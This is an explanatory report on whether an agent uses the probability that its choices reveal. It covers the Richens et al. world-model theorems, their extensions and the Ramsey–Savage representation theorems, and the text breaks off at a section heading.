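# Does an agent use the probability that its choices reveal?

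## The question and the terms it needs

An observer can often compute a probability from the point at which an agent switches between two options. Decision theorists have long inferred people's beliefs from their bets in this way, and researchers now apply the same idea to artificial agents. This probability describes the agent's choices but does not establish whether the agent used any such estimate to make them.

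*Turns out general agents contain world models*, a blog post by kosti, describes a game that illustrates the problem. A player bets on one roll of a fair ten-sided die. Bet A pays $50 if the die shows 1, and bet B pays $y if it shows any other number. The player sees both prizes before choosing and aims to maximise expected winnings over 1,000 rolls. On average, bet A earns 50 × 1/10 = $5 a roll and bet B earns y × 9/10. The two are equal when y = 50/9, or about $5.56, so the best choice is A when y is below that amount and B when it is above. The value of y at which a player changes from one bet to the other is the *switching point*, written y*.

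The same sum also runs backwards. Suppose the observer knows the prizes and the switching point but not what the player makes of the die, and let p be the chance of a 1 by the player's own estimate. At the switching point the two bets look equally good to the player, so

50p = (1 − p)y*, which gives p = y*/(50 + y*).

A switch at $5.56 gives p = 1/10, the true figure. A switch at $10 gives 10/60, or 1/6 (kosti prints 0.16). The probability calculated this way is the *implied probability*. It assumes that the player wants as much money as possible and picks whichever bet has the higher expected winnings under that probability. A player who switches at $10 still takes A when the prize is $8, and earns $5 a roll on average where B would earn $7.20. Over the 1,000 rolls, that is $2,200 less.

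At the end of the post, kosti asks what follows if this player already knows that the chance is 1/10. The player would then have all the relevant information about the die, and 1/6 would not correspond to anything the player believes. kosti suggests that the player might be following a rule of thumb or might not know how to apply the facts. Neither the bets alone nor asking the player would show which explanation is right, because someone can give the correct chance for the die and still keep switching at $10.

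### Policy, goal, regret and world model

kosti was writing about a theorem from *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, and most of the vocabulary comes from that paper.

A *policy* is the rule that maps an agent's situation and goal to an action, however that rule is implemented. For example, "Take A below $10, otherwise B" is the same policy whether a person follows it after long thought or a machine follows it from a printed card. The definition leaves out what happens between the situation and the action, which is the question here.

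A *transition probability* is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For a player about to roll, the action "bet on A" has a 1/10 chance of leading to the state "$50 richer".

Richens and colleagues define a *goal* as a set of states to reach now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence with a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the *goal depth*. Goals can also be alternatives. The paper's example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault.

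*Regret* is the fraction by which an agent's chance of success falls short of the best achievable chance. If the best possible policy has a 0.9 chance of success and the robot has a 0.72 chance, the robot's regret is 1 − 0.72/0.9 = 0.2. Unlike the theorem, the dice game counts dollars instead of successes and varies a prize instead of a goal, and kosti warns that the game does not follow the theorem's rules.

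In this report, a *world model* is an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. Others use the term more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and predictors of an action's consequences, and adds that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. In that last sense, an agent can have a world model without ever predicting anything, which is where much of the confusion about what agents know begins.

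### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who reports that an agent "has" the probability p may mean any of the following.

1. The policy contains information about p. Anyone who has the policy and knows the goal can compute p, or come close.
2. An internal state carries an estimate of p. Something inside the agent takes a value that stands for the chance.
3. That state drives the choice. If someone changes the state and nothing else, the choice changes. This is *use* of the estimate.
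4. The state drives the choice in a way that serves the goal. When the estimate changes, the choice moves in the direction that the goal calls for. This is *goal-serving use*.

A simple machine playing kosti's game can reveal a probability through its choices without using it. Suppose the machine plays from a printed list with a letter for every whole-dollar value of y: A up to $5 and B from $6 upwards. An observer who tries every prize can place the switching point between $5 and $6, and therefore p between 5/55 and 6/56, or roughly 0.091 to 0.107. That is good information about the die. But when the prize is $8, the machine reads only the row for $8, which contains B and would contain B for any p below 8/58, about 0.138. The whole list carries p in the sense that an observer can work p out from it, but no part of the machine ever reads the whole list, and nothing in the machine has the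 value 0.1.

If we add a counter that records the rolls and shows the share of 1s on a small screen, it will show something close to 0.1 after a few thousand rolls. The machine then has a fairly accurate internal estimate. The bets still come from the list, so setting the counter to 0.5 by hand changes the screen but none of the bets.

Real systems come close to this. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation *inert* in a given context if it is present but plays no causal part in the response. They gave language models long strings of unrelated words produced by a random walk over a hidden grid, with one word for each square. The models' internal representations came to mirror the grid, with those of words for neighbouring squares growing more alike. They then showed four open-weight models (models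 whose parameters anyone can download) a few examples of a rule such as "answer with the word two squares down" and asked for the next case. All four struggled, with accuracy reaching about 40 per cent on a four-by-four grid, one of the easier settings. Some models passed 75 per cent on that grid when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so the difficulty of the rule cannot fully explain the poor results.

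In the same work, the models continued the walk reliably when they could do so immediately, but badly when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply. They encoded the grid about equally well in both cases. It seems that a model can use an estimate for one task and not for another, so a claim about use should name the task.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, report something closer to kosti's player. They had a language model find its way through a small maze drawn in text, and they single out three cases in which it correctly answered that a direction was blocked and still chose to move that way. Three cases only illustrate the gap. The researchers also asked their questions in separate runs, so the answers show what the model could report about the maze but not what was active in it when it chose. Their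 attempts to redirect the model by editing its internal activity mostly failed, but they do not conclude that the information played no causal role in its choices, since other edits might have worked.

An agent may not use a world model even when one is supplied from outside. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) studies agents that could use a simulator before acting. Most of them rarely did. In the agent tasks, most did worse on average with the simulator than without it, though the GPT-5 family was an exception.

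An estimate can also affect a choice and make it worse. Suppose a machine stores p = 0.1 and sets its switching point at 1/p dollars. It switches at $10, like the player in the post. If the stored figure changes to 0.2, the switching point drops to $5, so the machine does use its estimate. But a higher probability of a 1 makes bet A more attractive, so the switching point should rise to 50 × 0.2/0.8 = $12.50 to serve the goal. An observer applying the usual formula would infer that the probability had fallen from 1/6 to 1/11, when the machine's own estimate had doubled. A machine that sets its switching point at 50p/(1 − p) moves it in the right direction, and is the only machine described here that meets all four claims.

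The stronger claims do not always imply the weaker ones. For example, a player who knows that the chance is 1/10 but switches at $10 out of habit has an accurate internal estimate that the policy does not reflect.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make similar distinctions for research on the inner workings of neural networks. They distinguish information that a network represents from information that its computation uses, and showing that a component matters from showing what it does. They illustrate the second distinction with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its song at once, but a bird with a permanent lesion in the same region recovers. The results differ because sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream. A change in behaviour after tampering with a state therefore does not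 by itself show what that state does. Hu and colleagues use "causal role" for any operation that a component performs, which is broader than service to a goal. Their second distinction still applies to the machine with the 1/p rule, because its estimate matters, but someone who knew only that would guess wrongly what the estimate does.

### What the theorem does not show

Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can compute an approximate world model from the choices of any agent that is capable enough across a wide enough range of goals, whatever the agent's internal design. Their presentation suggests a strong reading of this result. The paper's title in the conference proceedings is *General agents need world models*, and a heading on their poster is "Agents = World models". They write in the abstract that such an agent "must have learned a predictive model of its environment".

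Richens and colleagues are more careful in their paragraph on limitations, where they write that the theorem proves the existence of a world model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)", and that they can make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. In the terms above, the theorem establishes that the policy contains information about the transition probabilities. It does not establish anything about internal estimates, about use, or about whether any use serves the goal.

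Elsewhere, the paper states that its aim is to recover the environment's true dynamics, not the subjective model that the agent uses to produce its actions. The argument depends on the agent's competence. An agent that succeeds at enough goals must choose much as it would with the right probabilities, whatever produces its choices. The player who switches at $10 has not shown such competence. The figure of 1/6 is wrong for the die, and it describes the player correctly only if the player maximises expected winnings.

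They also concede that their method can underestimate an agent. An agent that has learned an accurate model but makes planning errors may fail the competence test, and the method might then miss knowledge that examining the agent's internals would reveal. A player who knows the odds but bets badly is an example. A variant of the theorem recovers the agent's subjective model, but it assumes that the agent has such a model and acts more or less consistently with it. Anyone who doubts that the agent uses the probability its choices reveal will not accept that assumption.

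Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, later extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part, but this did not close the gap. The proof again works from choices alone, so it supports a weaker claim than Cifuentes's statement that an optimal agent "knows the underlying world". The paper itself gives a reason to be cautious about the word "knows", because when a goal refers to states that the agent cannot see, the agent can achieve it without knowing that it has.

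### When circumstances change

As long as the game stays the same, the machine with the printed list, the machine with the list and the counter, and the machine that computes 50p/(1 − p) from a stored estimate of 0.1 all place the same bets on whole-dollar prizes.

If the die is replaced with one that shows 1 on a fifth of its rolls, the right switching point becomes $12.50. The machine that computes its switching point will reach this value once its estimate has caught up with the new die. The other two will still choose B whenever the prize is $6 or more. At a prize of $9, B earns them an average of $7.20 a roll, while A would earn $10, so each loses about $2,800 over 1,000 rolls, even though the one with the counter correctly displays 0.2 the whole time. An observer who had computed 1/10 from the old bets, and assumed it was an estimate the machines acted on, would have expected all three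 to adapt.

Knowing that an agent acts on a world model would not entirely remove the difficulty. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that such a model guides the agent's behaviour and ask what an observer can then predict. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. They construct two internal models that agree on everything the observer has seen. Under both, the first treatment succeeds in 40 per cent of cases and the second in 60 per cent. Then the patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. One model now gives the first treatment a 20 per cent chance of success and the second 80 per cent, while the other gives 80 and 40. The two models now favour opposite treatments, and the observer cannot tell from the agent's past behaviour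 which one it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues can still rule out some choices in some new circumstances, because they assume the agent still picks whatever is best according to its own model. On that assumption, a player who has learned of the new die takes bet A at $9. The machine with the counter has the new odds on its screen but takes bet B.

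## How to read a probability off an agent's choices

In the dice game, the observer raised a prize until the player changed bets. Richens and colleagues find the same kind of switching point by raising a number in the agent's goal. The agent tries to bring about one of two outcomes, and its first action shows which one it is pursuing.

The observer must be able to set the agent's goals and see how it responds. The observer then works out the agent's world model from its goals and policy. Planning instead works out a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from a policy and a world model.

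### The choice the agent faces

Suppose a robot stands at a control panel with a worn button that starts a pump on one press in ten. The robot can always stop the pump and return to the panel. An observer who has never tried the button wants to find the transition probability p, which is 0.1.

The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- raise its left arm, then press the button n times and have the pump start at most k times;
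- raise its right arm, then press the button n times and have the pump start more than k times.

The robot cannot influence how often the pump starts. All it can do is pick the likelier alternative, and it has to commit itself with its first movement. If it does anything else first, it fails for certain. (Richens and colleagues use the action under test and one other action as the two signals, but any two different actions would do.)

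The goal has no deadline and the robot can always get back to the panel, so a sensible robot will eventually complete all n presses. Its chance of success then depends only on p, k, n and the arm it raised.

The observer proceeds as follows.

1. Choose the transition to measure and the number of attempts, n.
2. Set k to 0, give the agent the goal and note its first action.
3. If the agent goes for "more than k", raise k by one and ask again.
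4. Stop at the first k for which the agent goes for "at most k". This is the switching point, k*.
5. Estimate the transition probability as (k* − 1/2)/n.

The observer needs only the first action, so the robot never has to press the button. The observer also doesn't have to ask every question on the list. With 50 attempts, a search that halves the remaining range each time can find a switching point in six questions. To recover a whole world model, the observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

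### Why the switch comes at the median

The number of starts in n presses follows the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of successes in n independent attempts. As k rises, "at most k" becomes more likely, and an optimal agent switches to it from "more than k" once its chance is at least one half. The smallest such k is the median of the distribution.

The table below shows the chances near the middle for the button with 50 presses. The last column gives the agent's regret if it picks the less likely alternative.

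| k | At most k starts | More than k starts | Regret of the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.431 | 0.569 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.616 | 0.384 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.770 | 0.230 | 0.70 |

An optimal robot raises its right arm for every k up to 4 and its left arm from 5 onwards. The switching point is therefore 5, and the estimate is 4.5/50 = 0.09.

The median of a binomial distribution lies within one of its mean, np. Dividing the switching point by n therefore gives an estimate within 1/n of p. The procedure subtracts a half from k* because the agent switched somewhere between k* − 1 and k*, and the midpoint is a natural guess.

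For the button, the midpoint estimate of 0.09 is slightly too low. The median is 5 for any p between about 0.093 and 0.113, so a perfect agent that switches at 5 shows only that p lies in that range. If the button worked 9 per cent of the time, "at most 4" would have a probability of 0.528 and a perfect agent would have switched at 4. The simpler estimate k*/n gives 0.10, which happens to be exact. The two estimates differ by 1/(2n), so the choice between them matters less as the number of attempts grows.

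### What happens when the agent makes mistakes

Real agents do not always pick the more likely alternative. Suppose the robot's regret may be as high as 0.3 on any of these goals.

At k = 3, the robot must still choose "more than 3", because the alternative has a regret of 0.67. At k = 5, it must choose "at most 5", because the alternative has a regret of 0.38. The robot may choose either option only at k = 4, where the less likely one has a probability of 0.431 against 0.569, and so a regret of 0.24.

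The switch can therefore come at 4 or 5, giving an estimate of 0.07 or 0.09. An observer who sees a switch at 4 cannot tell whether the robot made a permitted mistake or the button works less than one time in ten. If the permitted regret rises to 0.4, the switch can also come at 6, giving an estimate of 0.11.

### Theorem 1

The theorem turns this reasoning into a guarantee. Write δ for the agent's greatest permitted regret and N for the goal depth up to which the limit holds. The estimate of any transition probability p then satisfies

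|estimate − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Each attempt involves two sub-goals, reaching the right state to take the action and then obtaining the specified result. The signal at the start adds one more, so n attempts make a goal of depth 2n + 1. For example, 50 presses make a goal of depth 101.

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities do not change over time, and that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the state fully and always responds to the same situation and goal in the same way. They do not assume that the agent has coherent preferences or follows any axioms of rational choice.

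The proof starts from the two answers on either side of the switch. Let X be the number of successes in n attempts. The agent went for "at most k*", so that alternative's chance must be at least (1 − δ) times the chance of "more than k*". One step earlier it went for "more than k* − 1", which gives a similar limit from the other side. Together these imply that

P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

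For a perfect agent, the right-hand side is 1/2, so k* must be a median. For an agent with a permitted regret of 0.3, it is about 0.41, so both 4 and 5 qualify in the example. Richens and colleagues then use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its mean, to show that k* is within √[np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)] of np. For a perfect agent, this bound is one standard deviation. Dividing by n and converting attempts to depth gives the theorem.

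This argument uses k*/n as the estimate, although the published procedure returns (k* − 1/2)/n. The difference is clearest when a transition is certain to happen. An agent with regret below 1 then chooses "more than k" until k reaches n, so k*/n is exactly 1, as the bound requires. With 50 attempts, the published procedure would return 0.99. The formula with the 1/2 belongs to a separate calculation for nearly optimal agents and many attempts, where the error shrinks in proportion to δ/√N plus 1/N.

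For the button and 50 presses, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.042 if the agent is perfect and at most 0.051 if its regret can reach 0.3. These bounds are much larger than the errors in the example because they cover the worst case. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, an observer needs 900 presses with a perfect agent, about 1,290 with a regret of 0.3 and 9,000 with a regret of 0.9. An observer can recover an accurate world model even from a poor agent if the agent's regret stays below 1 on long enough goals.

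The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the button worked once in a thousand presses, the bound for a perfect agent and 50 presses would be about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. A perfect agent switches at 0 for every p up to about 0.014, because 50 presses will then most likely produce no starts. It can therefore treat chances of one in a hundred and one in a million alike and still make the right choice each time.

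The proof uses the limit on regret for only about n goals per transition, not for every goal of the stated depth. But the limit has to hold on each of those goals separately. If the agent is certain to fail on even one of them when success was possible, δ is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

If N is 1, the bound in Theorem 1 involves division by zero, so Theorem 1 leaves open whether short-sighted agents can do without a world model or whether the method fails to find one. Theorem 2 answers this question for goals that the agent must achieve immediately after its first action. Even if an agent is optimal for every such goal, its choices place no limits on any individual transition probability.

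Suppose the panel has two buttons, and the robot wants the pump to be running at the next step. It presses the first button. The observer can infer that this button is at least as likely to work as the second, but the chances might be 0.1 and 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.8. A robot that wants only the immediate result can choose between the buttons just by knowing which is more likely to work.

Richens and colleagues prove the general result by considering an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice there is optimal for every one-step goal, so any choices the observer sees are compatible with such an environment. The probability of reaching a particular state is the same for every action, but it could be anything from 0 to 1.

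The argument also works when actions are only nearly tied. One can shrink the differences between actions in the real environment almost to nothing, and move the shared chance nearly anywhere, without changing which action is best for any one-step goal.

The longer goals avoid this problem because they supply a scale. The chance of "at most 5 starts in 50" depends on p and on numbers the observer has chosen, so when the agent compares it with "more than 5", p is the only unknown. In the dice game, the prizes supplied the scale. A one-step goal sets the same target whichever action the agent takes, so the agent compares two unknown chances.

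### What the 2025 experiment tested

Richens and colleagues also tried to recover world models from agents they had trained. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead from any state to at most five states. Each agent learned about the environment from a random walk of between 500 and 10,000 steps. They trained ten agents, on different walks, at each of 11 walk lengths.

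They used a simpler version of the procedure, which compares runs of successes and failures. If the agent treats failure as more likely than success on a single attempt, the observer offers it a choice between n failures in a row and k successes in a row, and raises k until the agent chooses the failures. For the worn button, 50 failures in a row have a chance of about 0.005. Two starts in a row have a chance of 0.01 and three have a chance of 0.001, so an optimal agent switches at k = 3. The observer then solves P^2.5 = (1 − P)^50, where 2.5 is again the midpoint of the last step, and gets about 0.106.

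The next table shows part of the results. Each figure is the average gap between the recovered and true transition probabilities for a given training length and maximum goal depth.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.137 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.108 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.031 |
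| 600 | 0.155 | 0.104 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

The average error fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents and shallowest goals to 0.031 for the most experienced agents and deepest goals, even though the agents did not meet the conditions of Theorem 1. At every training length and goal depth, the agents' regret was 1 on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Low average regret was enough for the method to work well in this environment.

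These results are good evidence that an outsider can extract a world model from an agent's choices, but they aren't evidence that capable agents use one, because the researchers built these agents to do so and tested only whether the model could be read from outside. Each agent stored a model of the transition probabilities it had learned on its walk. When it had to choose between a run of n successes and a run of m failures, it took P from that model, compared Pⁿ with (1 − P)ᵐ, and chose the run with the larger value. If someone had raised the stored value of P, the agent would have become more willing to bet on successes, as its goal required.

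For the shortest walks, with 500 steps of training, the error falls only from 0.171 to 0.155 as the maximum depth rises from 10 to 600, and it does not improve beyond a depth of 200. If the method's estimates had been converging on the true probabilities, deeper goals should have continued to reduce the error. The likelier explanation is that the estimates were converging on the agent's own model, which was wrong, and that the remaining error was the agent's.

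A rough calculation supports this explanation. The environment has 100 combinations of state and action, so a walk of 500 steps visits each about five times on average, and a walk of 10,000 steps about a hundred times. Each combination has at most five possible results, so a chance of one in five is typical. An agent that estimates this chance by counting how often the result occurs will be off by about 0.13 on average after five visits and about 0.03 after a hundred. The walks did not visit every combination equally often, which would make the estimates from shorter walks worse. The errors in the bottom row of the table, 0.155 and 0.031, are close to what the agents' own ignorance would produce.

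The published table compares the recovered probabilities only with the true ones. A direct test would compare them with the probabilities stored in the agents. Still, the agents used their stored models to choose, so it would be surprising if their choices revealed different probabilities. The procedure came close to the true probabilities when agents were well trained. For badly trained agents, it seems to have recovered a mistaken belief, which was possible only because the agents had beliefs and acted on them consistently.

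The researchers also report that the average error falls in proportion to one over the square root of goal depth, as in Theorem 1. Depth here means the greatest depth that an agent could handle with an average regret of 0.04. Agents could handle greater depths because they had trained for longer, which improved the stored model and so reduced both the agent's regret and the error in what the observer recovered. The relationship is therefore unsurprising for agents built this way, and it does not show that an agent with a different design would follow the same curve.

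### Agents that randomise

Many trained agents choose partly at random, and Theorem 1 does not cover them. Cifuentes adapts the procedure by looking at how often the agent takes each first action. The agent should usually choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. The observer finds the last k at which the agent chooses "more than k" at least as often as "at most k", and divides that k by n. The observer would have to ask each question many times to learn the frequencies.

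This version works only if the agent's regret is below 1/2. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every question has a regret of at most 1/2 each time, but its choices reveal nothing about p. The chances of the two alternatives add up to 1, so the agent succeeds exactly half the time whatever p is, and the best achievable chance is at most 1.

Even below the limit, randomising makes the switching point less precise. In the worn button example with a permitted regret of 0.3, a robot that always chose "more than 5" at k = 5 would have a regret of 0.38, which is too high. A robot that chose it half the time would have a regret of only 0.19. It can therefore randomise at k = 5 as well as at k = 4, and its preferred arm can change at 4, 5 or 6. For 50 attempts, the error bound is about 0.104, which is twice the bound for an agent that does not randomise and slightly more than the probability itself.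 The bound shrinks with more attempts, but it grows without limit as the permitted regret approaches 1/2.

Cifuentes compares this with randomised algorithms, which can often solve a problem without the deeper understanding that a deterministic method needs. An agent that mixes its choices doesn't have to work out which alternative is better when the two are close. It must still do so when they are far apart, and those cases are enough to locate p.

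### Agents that cannot see where they are

Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when the agent receives only partial information about the state, even when every state looks identical. An agent that cannot tell states apart can still reveal the transition probabilities because the goals require judgement only in its first action, the opening signal. They have no deadline, so after the signal an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as many times as necessary. Its chance of success is the same as that of an agent that can see the state.

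The theorem simply assumes that the agent makes this judgement well enough to stay within the regret limit.

The result also depends on how the observer states the goals. Cifuentes states them in terms of the environment's real states, including those the agent cannot identify. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, every policy would do equally well and an optimal agent's choices would reveal nothing. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking a long time, because moving at random would no longer be the best way to carry out the presses.

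### Simpler goals

The goals in the original procedure are simple to describe but very large when written out. "At most 5 starts in 50 presses" covers every order in which those starts could occur, and each order counts as a separate alternative under the definition of a goal. The two halves of the choice together contain 2⁵⁰ sequences, more than a quadrillion.

Cifuentes shows that a goal needs only two sequences, a run of successes or a run of failures, as in the 2025 experiment. For agents that do not randomise, the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n. This is faster than the 1/√n of Theorem 1 for an agent with some fixed regret. For a perfect agent, the original procedure already gave an error of at most 1/n, so the new goals are simpler but do not make the error shrink faster.

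This brings the theorem closer to agents that someone might build, since an agent needs to be competent on far fewer goals. But both alternatives soon become very unlikely. For the worn button, the more likely alternative, out of 50 failures and three successes, has a chance of about one in 200. An observer checking the agent's regret by letting it carry out the task would need thousands of trials to see the agent succeed more than a handful of times.

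### How little a single goal reveals

All these procedures give the agent many goals. An observer learns much less from watching an agent pursue one fixed goal. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much such an observer learns. They consider an agent whose reward depends on its current state and whose policy gives one action for each state. The observer knows the reward but initially treats all possible environments as equally likely, and then learns which policy is optimal.

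An observer who learns which policy is optimal gains exactly n log m bits of information, where n is now the number of states and m is the number of actions. Logarithms are to base 2, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. There are mⁿ policies, since the agent has m options in each of n states, and in almost every environment exactly one of them is best. Swapping the labels on the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an equally likely environment where another is best, so each policy is best in the same share of environments. Learning which one is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which is n log m bits.

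For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, as in the 2025 experiment, this comes to about 46 bits. Fully describing such an environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the optimal policy for one reward provides about one bit for every 41 probabilities. The exact amount depends on the observer's starting assumptions, but no other assumptions would give a higher average, because the number of possible policies is fixed.

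The calculation covers rewards over a fixed number of steps, rewards that count for less the later they arrive, and long-run average rewards. It applies only to optimal policies that use no randomness or memory, and Harwood and colleagues leave imperfect agents for later work.

It also covers rewards that depend on a single step, provided that the agent might start in any state. This is consistent with Theorem 2, which shows that an agent with only one-step goals reveals nothing about any transition probability. When the robot presses the first of two buttons, the observer learns which button is better. This gives the observer one bit of information and rules out half of the possible environments, but each button's own chance could still be anything from 0 to 1.

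Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form in which an agent stores this information. An agent may also know much more than its policy reveals. A planner that has all 1,900 probabilities correct to many decimal places and is set to maximise one reward would follow the same optimal policy as a printed list of 20 actions, and an observer would learn the same 46 bits from either.

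## Which beliefs, goals and decision rules fit the same choices

A planner and a printed list can have the same policy, and so can players who disagree about the probabilities of a die roll. In kosti's dice game, bet A pays $50 on a 1 and bet B pays $y otherwise. If a player switches from A to B at $10, this implies a probability of 1/6 for rolling a 1, if we assume that the player wants as much money as possible and picks the bet with the higher expected winnings. Players who don't fit one or both assumptions can also switch at $10.

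### Five players who switch at about $10

| Player | Chance of a 1, in the player's view | How the player chooses | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken about the die | 1/6 | Higher expected winnings | $10.00 |
| Risk-lover | 1/10 | Higher expected value, where $x is worth x to the power 1.365 | $10.00 |
| Overweights small chances | 1/10 | Higher value, after distorting the chances | $10.90 |
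| One-fifth rule | Any, or none | B whenever it pays at least a fifth of A | $10.00 |
| Old habit | 1/10 | Switches where a six-sided die would call for it | $10.00 |

The mistaken player values bet A at 50 × 1/6 = $8.33 and bet B at y × 5/6. These values are equal when y is 10.

The risk-lover knows the true chance but values each extra dollar more than the one before. If $x is worth x^a, the two bets are equally good when 0.1 × 50^a = 0.9 × y^a, or (50/y)^a = 9. A switch at $10 requires 5^a = 9, so a = ln 9/ln 5, or about 1.365. This player values $50 nine times as much as $10, which exactly offsets the $50 being nine times less likely.

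The player who overweights small chances follows a formula that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted in 1992 to people's choices between gambles. A prize of $x has the value x^0.88, and the player multiplies it by a weight instead of the probability. For a gain with chance p, the weight is

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

This gives 0.1863 for a chance of 0.1 and 0.7117 for a chance of 0.9. The player therefore switches when 0.1863 × 50^0.88 = 0.7117 × y^0.88, at about $10.90. The weights alone would put the switch at $13.09, but the value curve lowers it by making large prizes count for less.

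The one-fifth rule gives $50/5 = $10, and someone who follows it needs no opinion about the die. The last player knows that this die has ten sides but still switches at $10, which is the right point for the six-sided die they played with for years.

All five players take A at $9 and B at $11. Higher stakes would not help much to tell the players apart. If bet A paid $500, the mistaken player, the risk-lover and the player with the one-fifth rule would all switch from A to B at $100, and the player who overweights small chances would switch at about $109.

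Other combinations of belief and taste also fit these choices. A player who values $x at x^a and picks the option with the higher expected value will switch at $10 whenever their belief p equals 1/(1 + 5^a). That belief is 0.31 if the exponent a is 0.5, 1/6 (about 0.167) if it is 1, and 0.038 if it is 2. The switch at $10 narrows the possibilities to a curve of beliefs and exponents, and the observer gets 1/6 only by assuming an exponent of 1.

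### How Ramsey and Savage separated belief from desire

Decision theorists have long known that a single switching point cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its goals. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in an essay published in 1931, and the statistician Leonard Savage, in a 1954 book, showed how a richer set of choices could separate them.

Ramsey's method begins with an event that the person treats as an even chance, such as a coin toss where the person does not mind which side carries the better prize. The observer uses it to measure how much the person values different prizes before turning to other probabilities. Suppose the observer asks for the smallest certain sum a player would accept in place of a coin toss for $50 or nothing. The mistaken player would accept $25, while the risk-lover would want about $30.09, because 30.09^1.365 is half of 50^1.365. From the risk-lover's answer,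 the observer can work out the exponent and then the correct belief of 1/10.

Savage compared events directly by attaching the same prize to each. An observer might offer a player a choice between $50 if the die shows 1 and $50 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. Because the prize is the same, its value doesn't affect the choice. The mistaken player is indifferent when one ball in six is red, and the risk-lover is indifferent when one in ten is red.

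Results of this kind are called *representation theorems*. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) describe their typical form in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. If a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, ranking the options by expected value matches the person's own ranking for exactly one set of probabilities and one scale of values, apart from the choice of the scale's zero and unit. One of Savage's conditions is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must also prefer X to Z. Another is independence, which requires a choice between two options to depend only on the circumstances in which their results differ.

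These methods can give the wrong probability when a player does not meet their conditions. The player who overweights small chances gives the coin toss a weight of about 0.42 and would swap it for $18.69. From that swap, an observer using Ramsey's method would infer an exponent of about 0.70 and, with the switch at $10.90, a probability of 0.255. The simple formula from the dice game gives 0.179 for the same switch, which is closer to the 1/10 that the player believes. Savage's urn would give the right answer here, but his theorem does not cover this player, whose choices can violate independence. The player with the one-fifth rule is even further from meeting the conditions. When both bets pay $50, this player always chooses the one labelled B, so swapping the labels reverses the choice.

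People also violate these conditions. Meacham and Weisberg cite experiments in which participants reliably violated independence, and others in which they violated transitivity. In their everyday example, many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although the trip saves $10 either way.

### When a dollar is worth more in one outcome

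An agent can obey all of Savage's axioms and still not have the probabilities that his theorem yields, because those probabilities are unique only if a prize is assumed to be worth the same however the uncertain event turns out. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane examined this problem, called *state-dependent utility*, in 1990.

A sixth player knows that the chance of a 1 is 1/10 but loves winning on unlikely outcomes. To this player, a dollar won when the die shows 1 is worth 1.8 times as much as a dollar won on any other roll. Bet A is then worth 0.1 × 1.8 × 50 = 9. Bet B at $10 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so this player also switches at $10.

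Savage's urn does not reveal the difference. Suppose the dealer rolls the die whichever bet the player takes. A dollar won on a red ball is worth 1.8 if the die shows 1 and 1 otherwise, so it is worth 1.08 on average. If one ball in six is red, the urn bet is worth 50 × 1/6 × 1.08 = 9, the same as bet A. Ramsey's coin toss does not reveal the difference either, because this player would accept $25 for it.

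No set of bets with money prizes can distinguish the sixth player from the one who believes 1/6, because each choice depends only on probability multiplied by value. For the sixth player, these products are 0.18 for a 1 and 0.9 for any other number. Their ratio is one to five, the same as the ratio of 1/6 to 5/6. Savage's axioms require a player to rank prizes in the same order whatever the die shows, and the sixth player does, always preferring $50 to $10. But the axioms do not ensure that the difference in value between the prizes is the same in both cases.

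The same ambiguity arises outside games. A homeowner who pays a high price for fire insurance may think a fire is likely, or may expect to need money more if one happens.

### Whether the representation describes anything in the agent

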